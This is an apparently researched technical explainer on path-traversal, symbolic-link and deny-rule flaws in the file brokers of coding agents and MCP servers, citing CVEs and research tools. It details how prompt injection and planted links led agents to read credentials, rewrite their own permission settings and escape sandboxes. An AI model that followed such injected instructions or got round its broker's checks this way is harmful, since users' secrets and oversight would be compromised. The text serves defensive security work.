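# Path traversal, symbolic links and export scanning in the file brokers of coding agents

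## What a file broker does and how a path reaches a file

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor are coding agents. If a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test, it might open the test, search the source code for the function being tested, edit a few lines, run the test again and record the change in Git, the version control system most software projects use.

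The model can't open a file itself. It produces text, which can include a request to read or change a file at a given path. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a help page from the University of Vermont's IT service, explains that the model requests a tool and the tool acts on the machine. The file broker is the code that receives the request, decides whether to allow it, and carries it out. Several pieces of code may share this role.

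The broker checks file requests against the workspace, the directory tree in which the agent may work, which is usually the project folder. In Claude Code, the workspace is the directory where the session starts plus any the user adds. According to Anthropic's documentation, the reading and searching tools run freely inside it and ask the user before going outside. The broker relies mainly on two tests. A containment check determines whether the requested file is inside the workspace, and a deny rule blocks the agent from a particular file or directory, wherever it is. Both are ordinary code, which Anthropic's documentation describes as "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". A prompt instruction to stay out of a folder affects what the agent tries to do but not what the broker permits.

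The operating system's file permissions don't help much here. Linux grants access based on the user account that a process runs under, and the agent normally runs under the developer's account, so it can read any file the developer can, such as a private key. The broker therefore has to decide which of the developer's files the agent may access. It bases that decision on a path, which is a piece of text, but the harm depends on which file the path leads to.

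### Three routes to the same file

The broker is best placed to control file access when the model uses the product's own file tools, because it receives the path as a separate field, can work out where it leads, and opens the file itself. In Claude Code, these tools include Read, Edit, Write, Grep and Glob, and they run inside the product's own process. Anthropic says that Claude Code checks both the path the model requested and the path it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if it matches both paths, while a deny rule applies if it matches either.

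For a shell command, the broker receives only a line of text and has to infer which files the programs in that line will open. Claude Code recognises some common commands (`cat`, `head`, `tail`, `sed`, `tee`) and redirections to or from a named file, and it applies the file rules to the paths it finds there. The UT Austin lecture *Permissions and sandboxing* lists `cat` among the things that a rule against reading can't stop, which no longer matches Anthropic's documentation. But the lecture is still right that tool rules govern tool calls and aren't applied when a program that is already running opens a file. Anthropic's examples of what its rules miss are a recursive search that never names the file it reads and a Python or Node script that opens files itself.

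At that stage only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can check the path. It does so if the user has turned on an operating-system sandbox, which limits a process's access to files and the network. In Claude Code the sandbox is off by default, according to UT Austin. The University of Vermont warns its users that the sandbox confines shell commands and the processes they start, but not the built-in Read tool.

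An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, usually as a separate process. In *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to the protocol, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describe how a host application such as Cursor keeps one client per server, and how each server registers functions that the model may call over a local channel or the network. When the agent calls a file function on a local server, the host passes the tool's name and arguments to the server, which opens the file.

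Any path check on this route is in the server's code. The protocol lets a client tell a server which directories to treat as its roots, but leaves enforcement to the server or its environment. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a typical local installation, the user approves a call based on its declared arguments, and the server then acts with all of the user's file permissions. Claude Code's MCP rules match the tool's name. A deny rule passed on the command line can also match an argument, but Anthropic notes that the comparison uses the literal text the model sent, before any normalisation.

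It is harder to say how often servers get this wrong. Of 4,806 servers that Huang and colleagues sorted by function, 787 (16.4%) could reach the file system although their stated purpose was something else. They acknowledge that this is a coarse signal, since a server that gives an agent a memory has good reason to save data to disk. The 150 vulnerable instances they confirmed are firmer evidence. In the main test, they planted a fake credential outside the area the tool was meant to access and counted a success only if the server's reply contained it. They then repeated the call inside a sandbox, which had to stop the disclosure and still let a legitimate call through.

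### How the operating system resolves a path

The kernel finds the file a path refers to in the same way whichever process opens it. The Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* describes the procedure. A path that begins with a slash starts at the root directory, and any other path normally starts at the process's current working directory. The kernel then looks up each component between the slashes in turn, in the directory it has reached so far. If the component is a directory, the search continues in that directory. ".." means the parent of the directory reached so far.

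A symbolic link is a file system entry that holds another path, which the operating system follows when a program opens the entry. When a link appears in the middle of a path, the kernel resolves the link's own path first, then continues with the remaining components from the directory it reaches. One link may lead to another, and Linux follows at most 40 while resolving a single path. When the last component is a link, some system calls follow it and others don't, so two calls with the same path can act on different objects. For example, `stat` reports on the file the link leads to, while `lstat` reports on the link itself.

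The canonical path is the absolute path left after the system resolves every link and "..". MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, advises programmers to obtain it from a built-in function, such as `realpath()` in C, before validating anything.

Normalising a path as text is no substitute for resolving it through the file system, because the two can give different results. Suppose the workspace is `/home/ana/project`, and `src/link` inside it is a symbolic link to the directory `/srv/shared/lib`. If the agent asks for `src/link/../config`, a broker that normalises the path as text removes both `link` and `..` and gets `src/config`, which is inside the workspace. The kernel follows the link before it applies the `..`, so it reaches `/srv/shared/config`, which is outside the workspace.

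| Component | Path according to the text | Place the kernel has reached |
|---|---|---|
| `src` | `/home/ana/project/src` | `/home/ana/project/src` |
| `link` | `/home/ana/project/src/link` | `/srv/shared/lib` |
| `..` | `/home/ana/project/src` | `/srv/shared` |
| `config` | `/home/ana/project/src/config` | `/srv/shared/config` |

The broker has approved a file in the workspace, but the process has opened one outside it. This happens only when the broker checks the shortened path and opens the original. If it had opened the shortened path, the agent would have received `src/config`, which is in the project but may not be the file the agent asked for.

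Opening the shortened path fixes only part of the problem, because a symbolic link can lead outside the workspace without any "..". In an example from a UT Austin lecture, the workspace `/repo` contains an entry `exports/latest` that links to `/private/payroll`. Normalising that path as text leaves it unchanged, and a text check accepts it even though the linked object is outside `/repo`. The broker has to resolve the path, including any links, before checking that it is inside the workspace. Even a correct canonical path may be out of date by the time the broker opens it, if the file system changes after the check (a check-to-use race).

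### What an attacker controls

Links that point outside a project are common and mostly harmless. They become a security problem when someone other than the user can choose where the path leads, which can happen in several ways.

An attacker who publishes a repository controls everything a developer clones from it, including file names, file contents and symbolic links, which Git also stores. The attacker can also put instructions for the agent in a README, the introductory file that people and agents tend to read first. In July 2026, the security company Wiz published *GhostApproval*, which tested six coding assistants against this combination. In all six, a planted link and instructions could lead the agent to a file outside the workspace.

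Vendors disagreed about whether this was their problem. Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed it, but Anthropic closed the report as outside its threat model, arguing that users confirm their trust in a directory before Claude Code starts there and had also approved the edit in question. The argument's weakness is that a developer usually has to trust the directory before reading its contents, and may well have started the agent to find out what they are. The practical gap has since narrowed. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the Edit and Write tools refuse a path that is itself a symbolic link.

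Prompt injection requires less access. The attacker puts text in material the agent reads, such as a comment on a bug report, a web page or a line in a log, and the agent obeys it as if it were an instruction from its user. Shen and colleagues trace the problem to the model, which can't reliably tell retrieved data from commands. An attacker who has only this method controls the request, meaning the path that the agent passes to a tool, but has no direct control over the disk. Huang and colleagues assume this attacker. A hostile repository can supply both text that steers the request and a link that redirects it.

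The agent can also create the link or path itself. It may do so because of an injection or for an ordinary reason, such as a build that expects a shared folder at a certain place. Either way, the agent is changing the file system during the same session in which the broker checks its requests, so a scan of the repository at the start will miss any links created later. The routes can also combine, as when a shell command creates a link that a built-in tool later follows.

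Four kinds of file need protection from all this:

- Credentials, such as SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and cloud access keys. Reading them is enough to do harm.
- Start-up files, which a shell runs whenever the user opens a terminal. A line added there runs later, outside the agent and its controls.
- The agent's own settings. The broker's rules live in files, and an agent that can rewrite them can widen its own permissions.
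- Other repositories, on the same disk or within reach of the same account. Shen and colleagues recount an attack from early 2025 in which planted files in public GitHub repositories led an assistant to extract data from private ones.

Some of these files lie inside the workspace. Claude Code's protected paths include `.claude`, which holds project settings, and `.git`, which holds the repository's own data. A containment check alone would let an agent write to both.

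### The standard weakness classes

Security advisories usually label such faults with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Four of its entries matter most for file brokers.

- CWE-22, path traversal: as MITRE defines it, a program builds a path from outside input, intends it to stay beneath one directory, and fails to neutralise elements such as ".." that lead out.
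- MITRE's *CWE-59*, link following: a program opens a file by name and doesn't prevent that name from being a link to an unintended file.
- MITRE's *CWE-61*, UNIX symbolic link following: a program opens a symbolic link without sufficient regard for a target outside the area it should keep to.
- MITRE's *CWE-367*, the check-to-use race: a program checks a resource, and the resource changes before use in a way that invalidates the check.

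The categories overlap. The path `src/link/../config` involves both CWE-22 and CWE-59, because the escape needs both the ".." and the link. CWE-59 is the parent of CWE-61 and also covers hard links, Windows shortcuts and Windows junctions. Wiz files its findings under CWE-61. They fit that entry's short description but not its full definition, because MITRE defines it as a composite that requires several weaknesses together, including a race condition. A link in a cloned repository can be exploited without a race, so CWE-59 is the safer label for it.

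### From reading a file to exporting a commit

The broker meets the question of where a path leads more than once in a task. The repair of a failing test involves roughly these decisions:

1. The agent asks to read a file. The broker resolves the path, applies the containment check and the deny rules, and returns the contents. From then on the model has them, and any later step can carry them further.
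2. The agent asks to edit or create a file. The broker makes the same checks on the destination and decides whether the user must approve. A new file has no canonical path yet, so the broker has to resolve the directory that will hold it.
3. The agent runs the test. The broker judges the text of the command, and the sandbox, if there is one, limits what the process can reach.
4. The agent stages the change. Git copies the file into the Git object database, the store in which it keeps the contents of every committed or staged file. Staging is therefore a read and needs a read's path check. Huang and colleagues found a Git tool that could stage a file from outside the repository, whose contents a later diff then returned.
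5. The agent commits. The broker decides which branch may receive the commit and whether Git may run the programs that the repository has configured for that event.
6. The export gate inspects the commit and any artefacts, meaning packages, logs and other files the work produced besides reviewed source code, and decides whether they may leave the workspace. A path check can't do this job, because by now a secret may sit in a file whose path is entirely proper.
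7. The agent pushes. The broker decides which remote repository and branch may receive the commit, and which credentials the push may use. After that the contents are on another machine, where none of the local rules apply.

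## Checks that compare paths as text

The simplest containment check uses only the text of the requested path and does not access the disk. It is often a single line of code, and flaws in that line have caused several published vulnerabilities in coding agents and MCP servers.

### No check at all

Some tools don't check the path at all. They join the value the agent supplied to a base directory and open the result. If the base is `/work/app` and the agent supplies `../notes.txt`, the tool opens `/work/notes.txt`.

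The omission is easy to spot when the argument is named `path`, and harder when the programmer thought of it as something else. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in lanhu-mcp, a server for project messages, that extracts a project number from a web address and builds a file path with it. The programmer expected digits, but the code accepts any string. Huang and colleagues found a similar fault in mcp-architect, where a project identifier let them write a test file outside the storage directory. Such faults can be very simple to repair, because an identifier restricted to digits can't contain a separator or "..".

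A broker can also skip a check because it fails to detect a path. In February 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) recorded that Claude Code misparsed ZSH's clobber syntax, a form of redirection that overwrites an existing file, so a shell command could write outside the working directory without a permission prompt. Anthropic has fixed the flaw, and users on automatic updates have the fix.

### Filtering out ".."

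A common first repair is to search the path for ".." or "../" and either delete it or refuse the request. Deleting is worse, because removing each "../" in a single pass can join the characters on either side into a new "../" that the code never checks. Refusing the request avoids that problem, but a plain search for ".." also rejects harmless names such as `1.0..2.0`.

".." means the parent directory only when it is a whole path component. Model Context Protocol's *path_security* documents a helper in the official Python SDK for MCP that follows this rule. The helper splits the value at every slash and backslash and tracks depth. An ordinary name adds one, ".." subtracts one, and the path fails if the depth ever falls below zero. So `a/../b` passes and `a/../../b` fails.

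The count is correct for the text of a path, but it doesn't account for symbolic links. For `src/link/../config` from the previous section, the count never falls below zero, yet the kernel resolves the path to a location in `/srv/shared`. Model Context Protocol recommends a different helper, `safe_join`, when the server knows its base directory.

### Absolute paths, Windows forms and encoded separators

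An absolute path can leave the workspace without "..". In Python, joining `/data` and `/etc/passwd` gives `/etc/passwd`, because the join silently discards the base when the second path is absolute. In Node, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, `path.join` keeps the base but `path.resolve` drops it.

Windows has more ways to write a path that ignores the base directory, and it also alters some names before opening them.

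| Form | Example | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Drive-absolute | `C:\data` | The named place on drive C |
| Drive-relative | `C:data` | The current directory of drive C |
| Root-relative | `\data` | The root of the current drive |
| Network (UNC) | `\\server\share` | Another machine |
| Trailing dot or space | `notes.txt.` | `notes.txt`, because Windows strips the ending |

A check for ".." or a leading "/" catches none of these. The drive-relative form is the easiest to miss because Python's own test doesn't class it as absolute, yet joining it to a base on a different drive also discards the base. `safe_join` rejects the first four forms on every operating system. It also rejects a harmless identifier such as `x:y`, because `x:` looks like a drive letter, so the developer has to exempt it.

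A text check can miss a slash that is URL-encoded as `%2F`. The file system doesn't decode `%2F`, so the kernel treats it as three ordinary characters in a file name. But if the broker checks the encoded path and a later component decodes it, the separator appears after the check. MCP servers can have this problem because they may offer files as resources, which have URL-like addresses. The safe order is to decode the path once, check the result, and pass on exactly that value. Sun and colleagues make the more general point that a confinement check works only if it comes after every transformation of the path.

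### Comparing a string prefix

Once a broker has dealt with all of this and has a clean absolute path, it still has to decide whether the path lies in the allowed directory, `/work/app`. The obvious test is whether the path starts with those characters.

| Requested path | Starts with `/work/app` | Lies inside `/work/app` |
|---|---|---|
| `/work/app/main.py` | Yes | Yes |
| `/work/app-secrets/key.pem` | Yes | No |
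| `/work/other/main.py` | No | No |

The test gives the wrong result on the second row because it stops comparing in the middle of a name. `/work/app-secrets` is a sibling of the allowed directory, and its path just happens to start with the same nine characters.

The correct comparison splits both paths into components. The allowed directory becomes `work`, `app`, and the requested path becomes `work`, `app-secrets`, `key.pem`. The file is inside only if the requested path begins with all of the allowed directory's components, whole and in order. Here the second component differs, so the broker refuses the request. Adding a slash to the allowed directory before comparing the paths as text has nearly the same effect, but a request for the directory itself then needs a separate equality test.

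Python's `is_relative_to` compares by component, but it treats ".." as a name like any other. It therefore accepts `/work/app/../app-secrets/key.pem` as a path inside `/work/app`.

Comparing paths by component can't detect a link such as `exports/latest` in the previous section, even when the path contains no "..", because the link exists only in the file system. `safe_join` therefore resolves the joined path on disk before comparing. It also resolves the base, since the workspace's path may itself contain a link. On macOS, `/tmp` links to `/private/tmp`, so a broker that resolved only the requested file would refuse every legitimate request under `/tmp`. Model Context Protocol warns that the result of the check holds only for the moment it is made.

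Anthropic shipped the prefix error in two products. The first was the Filesystem MCP server, which gives an agent file tools limited to directories that the user lists at start-up. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's report for the security company Cymulate, showed that the server tested paths with JavaScript's `startsWith`. This flaw, CVE-2025-53110, let an agent list, read and write files in any sibling directory whose name began with the allowed directory's name.

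The code Beber published also shows that resolving links wouldn't have been enough. The server did resolve the path and check it a second time, but with the same prefix test, and a fully resolved `/work/app-secrets/key.pem` still starts with `/work/app`. (The server's handling of links had a separate flaw, CVE-2025-53109.)

Beber reported the problem on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released the fix on 1 July. The vulnerability database OSV lists the affected versions in *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) as everything up to 0.6.2, and from 2025.1.14 until the fix in 2025.7.1. In the older numbering, the advisory describes versions before 0.6.3 as vulnerable, while OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) gives 0.6.4 as the fixed version. Both name 2025.7.1 as a fix, so that release or a later one is the safe choice.

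Claude Code had the same fault in its file tools. OSV's *GHSA-pmw4-pwvc-3hx2* (2025) attributes it to "prefix matching instead of canonical path comparison" and credits Beber with the report. Anthropic fixed it in version 0.2.111 and has since forced all versions before 1.0.24 to update, so current users aren't affected. OSV also lists the flaw as *CVE-2025-54794* (2025). That record names the same fixed version but gives a withdrawal date of 4 May 2026, without a reason.

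According to the advisory, an attacker could use the Claude Code flaw to reach files outside the workspace only if two conditions were met. A directory sharing the workspace's prefix had to exist, or the attacker had to be able to create one, and the attacker had to get untrusted text into the agent's context. The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Developers often keep `app-old` or `app-backup` next to `app`, and an old copy of a project is a likely place for a forgotten password.

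### Lists of forbidden names

A deny rule must match every name that the file system accepts for a file, because a request that uses a name it misses will go through. A containment check is easier to get right because it refuses any path it doesn't recognise.

Letter case is the simplest example. Windows and macOS usually treat `Config` and `config` as the same file, while Linux usually treats them as two. Cursor protected sensitive files such as `.cursor/mcp.json` with a case-sensitive comparison. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944*, an attacker could use prompt injection to change such a file on a case-insensitive file system and then run code on the machine. Editing an MCP configuration file can lead to running code because the file contains the commands that start the user's servers.

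The flaw affected versions up to 1.6.23, and Cursor fixed it in 1.7. Lakera, an AI security company, reports that the new version normalises paths and ignores case when comparing them. NVD's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) classifies the flaw as CWE-178, improper handling of case sensitivity, rather than path traversal. The requested path may be entirely inside the workspace, in which case a perfect containment check would have let it through.

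Accented letters in Unicode cause the same problem. The "é" in `résumé.txt` can be one character, or an "e" followed by a combining accent. The two spellings look identical on screen but differ as bytes. Linux file systems usually treat them as different names, but macOS treats them as the same name, so a deny rule that compares bytes can miss a protected file on a Mac. Normalising both names to the same Unicode form before comparing them fixes this. The trailing dots and spaces that Windows strips also need to be removed before the comparison.

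Ignoring such differences is safe for deny rules but not for containment checks. On Linux, a deny rule that ignores case may block an extra file, but a containment check that does so would accept `/work/App` as part of `/work/app`, a different directory. A broker should therefore ignore these differences in deny rules, but treat names as equal in a containment check only where the file system does.

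### How often servers make these mistakes

Huang and colleagues built a tool called MCP-FSD to search for these errors in MCP servers from nine public registries. They confirmed attacks on considerably fewer servers than the catalogue contained.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Servers in the catalogue | 21,097 |
| Local open-source servers selected for a start-up test | 7,222 |
| Servers sorted by function | 4,806 |
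| Servers with static analysis results | 4,292 |
| Servers flagged for a possible flaw | 2,818 |
| Separate findings in the flagged servers | 10,304 |
| Cases confirmed by running an attack | 150 |

For the static analysis, a language model read each server's source code without running it, picked out the arguments that could hold a path, and judged whether the code validated them before a file operation. It flagged 65.7% of the servers for which it returned a result.

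Missing validation made up 36.4% of the 10,304 findings, more than any other single type. Four kinds of faulty check made up another 61.6%: prefix comparisons, URL traversal, check-to-use races involving links, and lists of forbidden patterns. Rarer errors made up the remaining 2% or so.

By those figures, most of the problems come from checks that exist but don't work. Among the 150 confirmed cases, however, only 38 involved bypassing an explicit check, and the other 112 apparently had no check. The difference arises partly because one repository can produce many findings of the same type, and because some of the URL findings never expose a local file. The confirmed cases are the better guide for a developer deciding what to fix first, and they suggest looking for tools with no check.

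The faults also differ between the two main programming languages. Python accounted for 53.8% of the missing-validation findings, while Node accounted for 57% to 63% of each kind of faulty check. Huang and colleagues blame the lack of a containment helper in the TypeScript development kit, which leaves Node developers to write their own. That plausibly explains the Node figures, but not why Python developers so often leave the check out.

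Confirming a flaw requires knowing which files a tool is supposed to reach, and few servers state this, so MCP-FSD inferred a boundary for each tool. A language model drafted the boundary from the server's launch settings, the tool's description and its path arguments, and MCP-FSD then added the libraries and system files the server needs to run. The fake credential from the previous section went outside this boundary and a harmless file inside it. Each candidate then went through three runs.

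| Run | Result required |
|---|---|
| Attack without the sandbox | The reply contains the fake credential |
| Ordinary use with the sandbox | The call succeeds and the sandbox blocks nothing |
| Attack with the sandbox | The reply doesn't contain the credential |

Running the attack without the sandbox shows that the flaw is real on an unprotected machine. Repeating it with the sandbox shows whether the inferred boundary would have contained it. A sandbox that broke the server would also stop the attack, so the run with ordinary use is needed to rule that out.

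In 136 of the 150 cases, the evidence was an exact match with the planted text. In the other 14, it was a different sign, such as a file written in the wrong place or a change in the form of the reply. A plain path was enough for the attack in 144 cases. In the remaining six, the researchers had to put the path inside a valid document because the tool parsed its input before opening anything.

The 150 cases don't give a rate for MCP servers in general. Each case is one tool tested under one policy, so a single server can supply several, and the researchers tested only selected candidates that could plausibly return file contents. The sample was also narrow. It included only servers that would install and run locally, 97% of which used Node or Python, and one registry supplied 84% of those that started.

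The inferred boundaries are a more serious weakness, because Huang and colleagues didn't measure their accuracy. If a boundary is too tight, legitimate access counts as a violation, and if it is too loose, real violations are missed. The sandbox runs can't show whether the boundaries are accurate, because they test the sandbox against the same inferred boundaries, though a successful ordinary call does show that the boundary isn't too tight for that call.

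The static findings need even more caution. The researchers checked the model's labels by hand in a sample of 297 findings. Of those it labelled as faulty checks, 95.3% were faulty, and it missed one of the 142 faulty checks in the sample. But a faulty check may be in code that an attacker can't reach, or protect a file that isn't sensitive. The 2,818 flagged servers are therefore best treated as candidates for further investigation.

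The study probably misses flaws too. Its main test counts only what comes back in a reply, so it would usually miss a tool that silently overwrites a file outside its boundary. The study also didn't search systematically for combinations in which one tool writes a file and another reads it.

### Testing whether an agent can be led to the flaw

Huang and colleagues called the tools directly and assumed that an agent would make the same call. Sun and colleagues tested that assumption with VIPER-MCP, which begins with taint analysis to check whether a value that an outsider can set reaches an operation where it can do harm. For path traversal, it traces tool arguments to file functions (69 in JavaScript and TypeScript, 133 in Python) and raises an alert only if nothing on the way canonicalises the path. A second pass identifies which tool contains the flaw.

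A language model then writes requests meant to make an agent call that tool with a harmful argument. The system runs each request through a real agent, records what reaches the file function, and rewords the request if the attempt fails. For the large scan, the researchers counted a flaw as confirmed only if the harmful operation had a visible effect.

A scan of 39,884 repositories found 106 confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which had CVE numbers at publication. The scan covered path traversal, command injection (where an argument becomes part of a shell command) and server-side request forgery (where an attacker chooses the network address that a server contacts). The published list of assigned CVEs has 66 entries, of which 23 are path traversal and one more combines it with request forgery. Command injection is the most common type on the list.

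In a benchmark, VIPER-MCP also triggered a flaw in 120 of 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and raised no false alarms on 130 servers that two experts had judged safe. But VIPER-MCP itself had discovered 67 of the vulnerable servers. If it found all of those again, its ten misses were among the other 63, and its miss rate on those was about 16%, compared with the reported 7.7% overall. None of these rates is specific to path traversal.

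VIPER-MCP shows that an agent will pass on the harmful argument, which MCP-FSD assumes. MCP-FSD examines whether the file was outside the tool's proper scope, which VIPER-MCP addresses less fully. If a document reader accepts any path and its developer never promised to keep it to one directory, opening a file elsewhere isn't obviously a fault in the server.

The agent's behaviour can hide a missing check. In the lanhu-mcp attack, the agent at one point replaced the harmful value with an ordinary project number, but in the next round it passed a reworded version through. The defence that Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* also depends on the model's behaviour. It adds security guidance to the descriptions that the model reads and has the model review its own calls. In their test with 792 malicious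 prompts, only 0.13% of attacks succeeded. That is a strong result, and developers do not have to rewrite each server. But the defence changes only the calls the model makes, so a server with no path check will still open any file requested in a harmful call that gets through.

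## Symbolic links and other aliases for a file

A text check can't detect when two different paths lead to the same file. The usual cause is a symbolic link, which a developer can get just by cloning a repository.

### How a link arrives with a repository

Git stores a symbolic link almost exactly as it stores a text file. Every entry in a Git tree, Git's record of a directory, has a mode that identifies its type. An ordinary file has mode 100644, an executable file 100755 and a symbolic link 120000. The manual for Git's import tool gave the wrong mode for symbolic links until Hamano (2007) corrected it in *S_IFLNK != 0140000*.

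Git stores only the path a link points to as the link's content. Pearce (2007) explained to a user in *Symbolic link documentation* that Git treats links "as though they were plain text files". *Allow symlink blobs in trees during fast-import* (Pearce, 2006) made the import tool accept links by adding one line, because the tool could already store text.

On checkout, Git reads that text and creates a symbolic link with it as the target. One of Git's tests clones a repository with an entry called `bar`, then checks that `bar` is a symbolic link on disk and that its target is `asdf`. Git doesn't require the target to exist or to be inside the repository.

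An absolute symbolic link stores a fixed path, so it works only if that path exists on the developer's machine. An attacker who wants a file in a home directory has to guess where that directory is. If the agent creates the link during a session, it can look up the path first.

Setting Git's `core.symlinks` to false offers some protection, because Git then writes a small text file containing the target path instead of creating a link. A developer who only wants an agent to read an unfamiliar repository can clone it this way. However, the setting breaks projects that depend on their links, and it does not affect links created by other programs.

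### Links that leave the workspace and links that stay inside it

A containment check on the resolved path will refuse a link that points outside the workspace, such as one to a private key in the developer's home directory. The same check correctly allows a link from `notes.json` to `.claude/settings.json` in the same project, because the target is inside the workspace. Blocking that access requires a deny rule or a similar protection, which the broker must apply to the link's target.

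| The link leads to | Containment check on the resolved path | Deny rule applied to the link's name | Deny rule applied to the resolved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary file in the workspace | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| A protected file in the workspace | Allows | Allows | Refuses |
| A file outside, with no deny rule | Refuses | Allows | Allows |
| A file outside, with a deny rule | Refuses | Allows | Refuses |

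Many projects normally use links between their own folders, as in the first row of the table. Refusing every link would be simpler, but it would also block these.

According to Anthropic, when a user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the approval in `.claude/settings.local.json` and applies it to later sessions anywhere in that repository. An attacker who could write to that file through a link could grant the agent permissions that outlast the session. Wiz tried such a link on Claude Code. In its reasoning, the agent identified the target as "the Claude settings file", but the approval prompt showed only the link's name.

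Reading through a link can also do harm. In a test by Wiz, the assistant Augment read a file of fake cloud credentials through a link in the project and showed a key from it in the chat, without asking the user first. Augment had acknowledged the report but not released a fix when Wiz published in July 2026.

### A refusal that the server discarded

The Filesystem MCP server did resolve links and did test where they led. It still followed them out of its allowed directory, because of how it handled errors. The code that Beber published shows what happened to a request for a link whose target was an existing file outside:

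1. The server made the requested path absolute and checked it as text. The link itself was in the allowed directory, so it passed.
2. The server resolved the path, saw that the target was outside, and raised an error to refuse the request.
3. That error occurred inside a `try` block, and the block's `catch` branch runs when anything in the block fails. The programmers had written the branch for new files, which the server can't resolve because they don't exist yet.
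4. The `catch` branch resolved the parent directory of the requested path. This was the directory holding the link, which was allowed.
5. The function returned the original path. The server opened it, and the kernel followed the link.

The server had therefore detected the escape before allowing it. This flaw, CVE-2025-53109, didn't depend on the prefix error described earlier, because an attacker who could write to the allowed directory could put the link there. However, Beber combined the two flaws in his demonstration.

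Limiting the `catch` branch to the "no such file" error would have preserved the refusal in step 2, but a link whose target doesn't exist produces the same error as a missing file. The server would still have checked the link's parent directory and approved the path, and a write would then have created the target outside the allowed directory.

Beber used the flaw on macOS to write a launch agent, a file that tells the system to start a program when the user logs in. His launch agent started Calculator, which showed that writing a file could lead to running code. During the test, Claude checked the list of allowed directories again and remarked that its access might be a "security vulnerability", but the server had already granted it.

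OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01 as the fixed versions. Version 2025.7.01 also repaired the prefix error, so updating to it fixes both flaws.

### Deny rules that matched only the link's name

Claude Code's flaw was simpler, because its broker checked deny rules against a symbolic link's name but not against the file the link pointed to. Suppose a user forbids the agent to read `/etc/passwd`, and the project contains a link to that file called `test.py`. When the agent requests `test.py`, the broker finds no matching deny rule, and the kernel opens `/etc/passwd`.

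MITRE's *Claude Code* (2025) recorded this as CVE-2025-59829 on 3 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.120. MITRE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026) recorded the same weakness again on 6 February 2026 as CVE-2026-25724, which affected every version before 2.1.7. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) credits a HackerOne user called vinai, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) credits another called ofirh. Users on automatic updates have both fixes, and anyone updating by hand needs 2.1.7 or later.

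Terra Security's *When AI Becomes the Attack Surface* reports the second finding. The company's researcher noticed that many penetration-testing tools were wrappers around Claude Code running on the user's machine, and wondered what would happen if someone ran one on a malicious repository. He denied Claude Code access to a file, then made a link to it that looked like a source file. Claude Code followed the link and read the contents. In a real attack, a comment about a known vulnerability in the linked file could give the agent a reason to open it.

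Neither advisory explains why the first fix was insufficient. The first says that Claude Code "failed to account for symlinks", and the second says that it "failed to strictly enforce" its deny rules, which suggests that a check existed by then but didn't cover every case. One tool might still have been comparing names, or a later change might have undone the repair. Such a repair can involve many parts of the code. In the code editor Zed, the change *agent: Prompt for permission for symlinks outside the project* touched 19 files and added 4,168 lines, with separate edits to the tools that read, save and restore files. A broker that resolves paths in one shared function has fewer places where a check could be missed.

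MITRE's record gives CVE-2026-25724 a severity score of 2.3 out of 10 (low), while GitLab gives it 7.5 (high). The scores use different versions of the scoring system, but they also differ because the low score is based on a limited loss of confidentiality and the high score on a serious one. The high score seems more accurate for a deny rule, because users write such rules for the files they most want to keep from the agent.

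Checking only the resolved path would create the opposite gap. If a user denies `secrets/`, and `secrets` is a link to `/srv/keys`, a request for `secrets/a.pem` resolves to `/srv/keys/a.pem`, which the rule doesn't match. Checking both the requested and resolved paths against the rule, as Claude Code now does, blocks this request but not a direct one for `/srv/keys/a.pem`. To block that too, the broker has to resolve the path in the rule as well.

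### Cursor's fallback to the unresolved path

Cursor correctly resolved a path before checking it and writing to it. But MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) describes a version of the Write tool that, when it couldn't resolve a path, fell back to the original path and wrote without asking for approval. If the original path was a symbolic link inside the workspace, it passed the containment check, and the write followed the link outside the workspace.

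Resolution could fail because the target didn't exist or because part of the path lacked read permission. Resolving a path and writing to it can require different permissions, so a write can succeed even when resolution fails. The agent's commands run under the developer's account and can often change those permissions, so an attacker who controls the agent can cause the failure deliberately.

Cursor ran the agent's terminal commands in a sandbox by default, but this didn't prevent the attack. The sandbox allowed commands to create links inside the workspace, because a link is only text and creating one doesn't touch its target. The Write tool then followed the link without the sandbox's restrictions. According to Ravia's *DuneSlide* (2026), an attacker could use this to overwrite the helper program that enforced the sandbox, so that later commands ran outside it. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP*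 records the same combination in Claude Code, where a sandboxed process could create a link to a location outside the workspace and the unsandboxed main process would write through it.

According to Ravia, of the security company Cato Networks, the instruction to create the link could reach the agent through a web search result or a reply from an MCP server.

Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0. Two groups of researchers claim it under the same number, CVE-2026-50549:

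| | Ravia, Cato Networks | Wiz |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to Cursor | 19 February 2026 | 27 February 2026 |
| Origin of the link | The agent creates it after a prompt injection | It arrives with a cloned repository |
| User's part | Makes a harmless request | Accepts an edit that shows the link's name |
| Fixed version | 3.0 | 3.0 |

MITRE's record doesn't name a finder. Its text closely follows Ravia's report, including the failed resolution, the missing approval and the sandbox helper, and doesn't mention cloned repositories or a misleading edit screen. SecurityWeek's *Critical Cursor AI Code Editor Flaws* attributes the CVE number to Cato, but Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* attaches it to Wiz's finding. Probably the CVE describes the flaw Ravia reported and Cursor treated Wiz's finding as part of the same problem. Both attacks may even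 have used the same code, since Wiz's link pointed to an SSH file that many developers don't have, and a missing target would have triggered the fallback.

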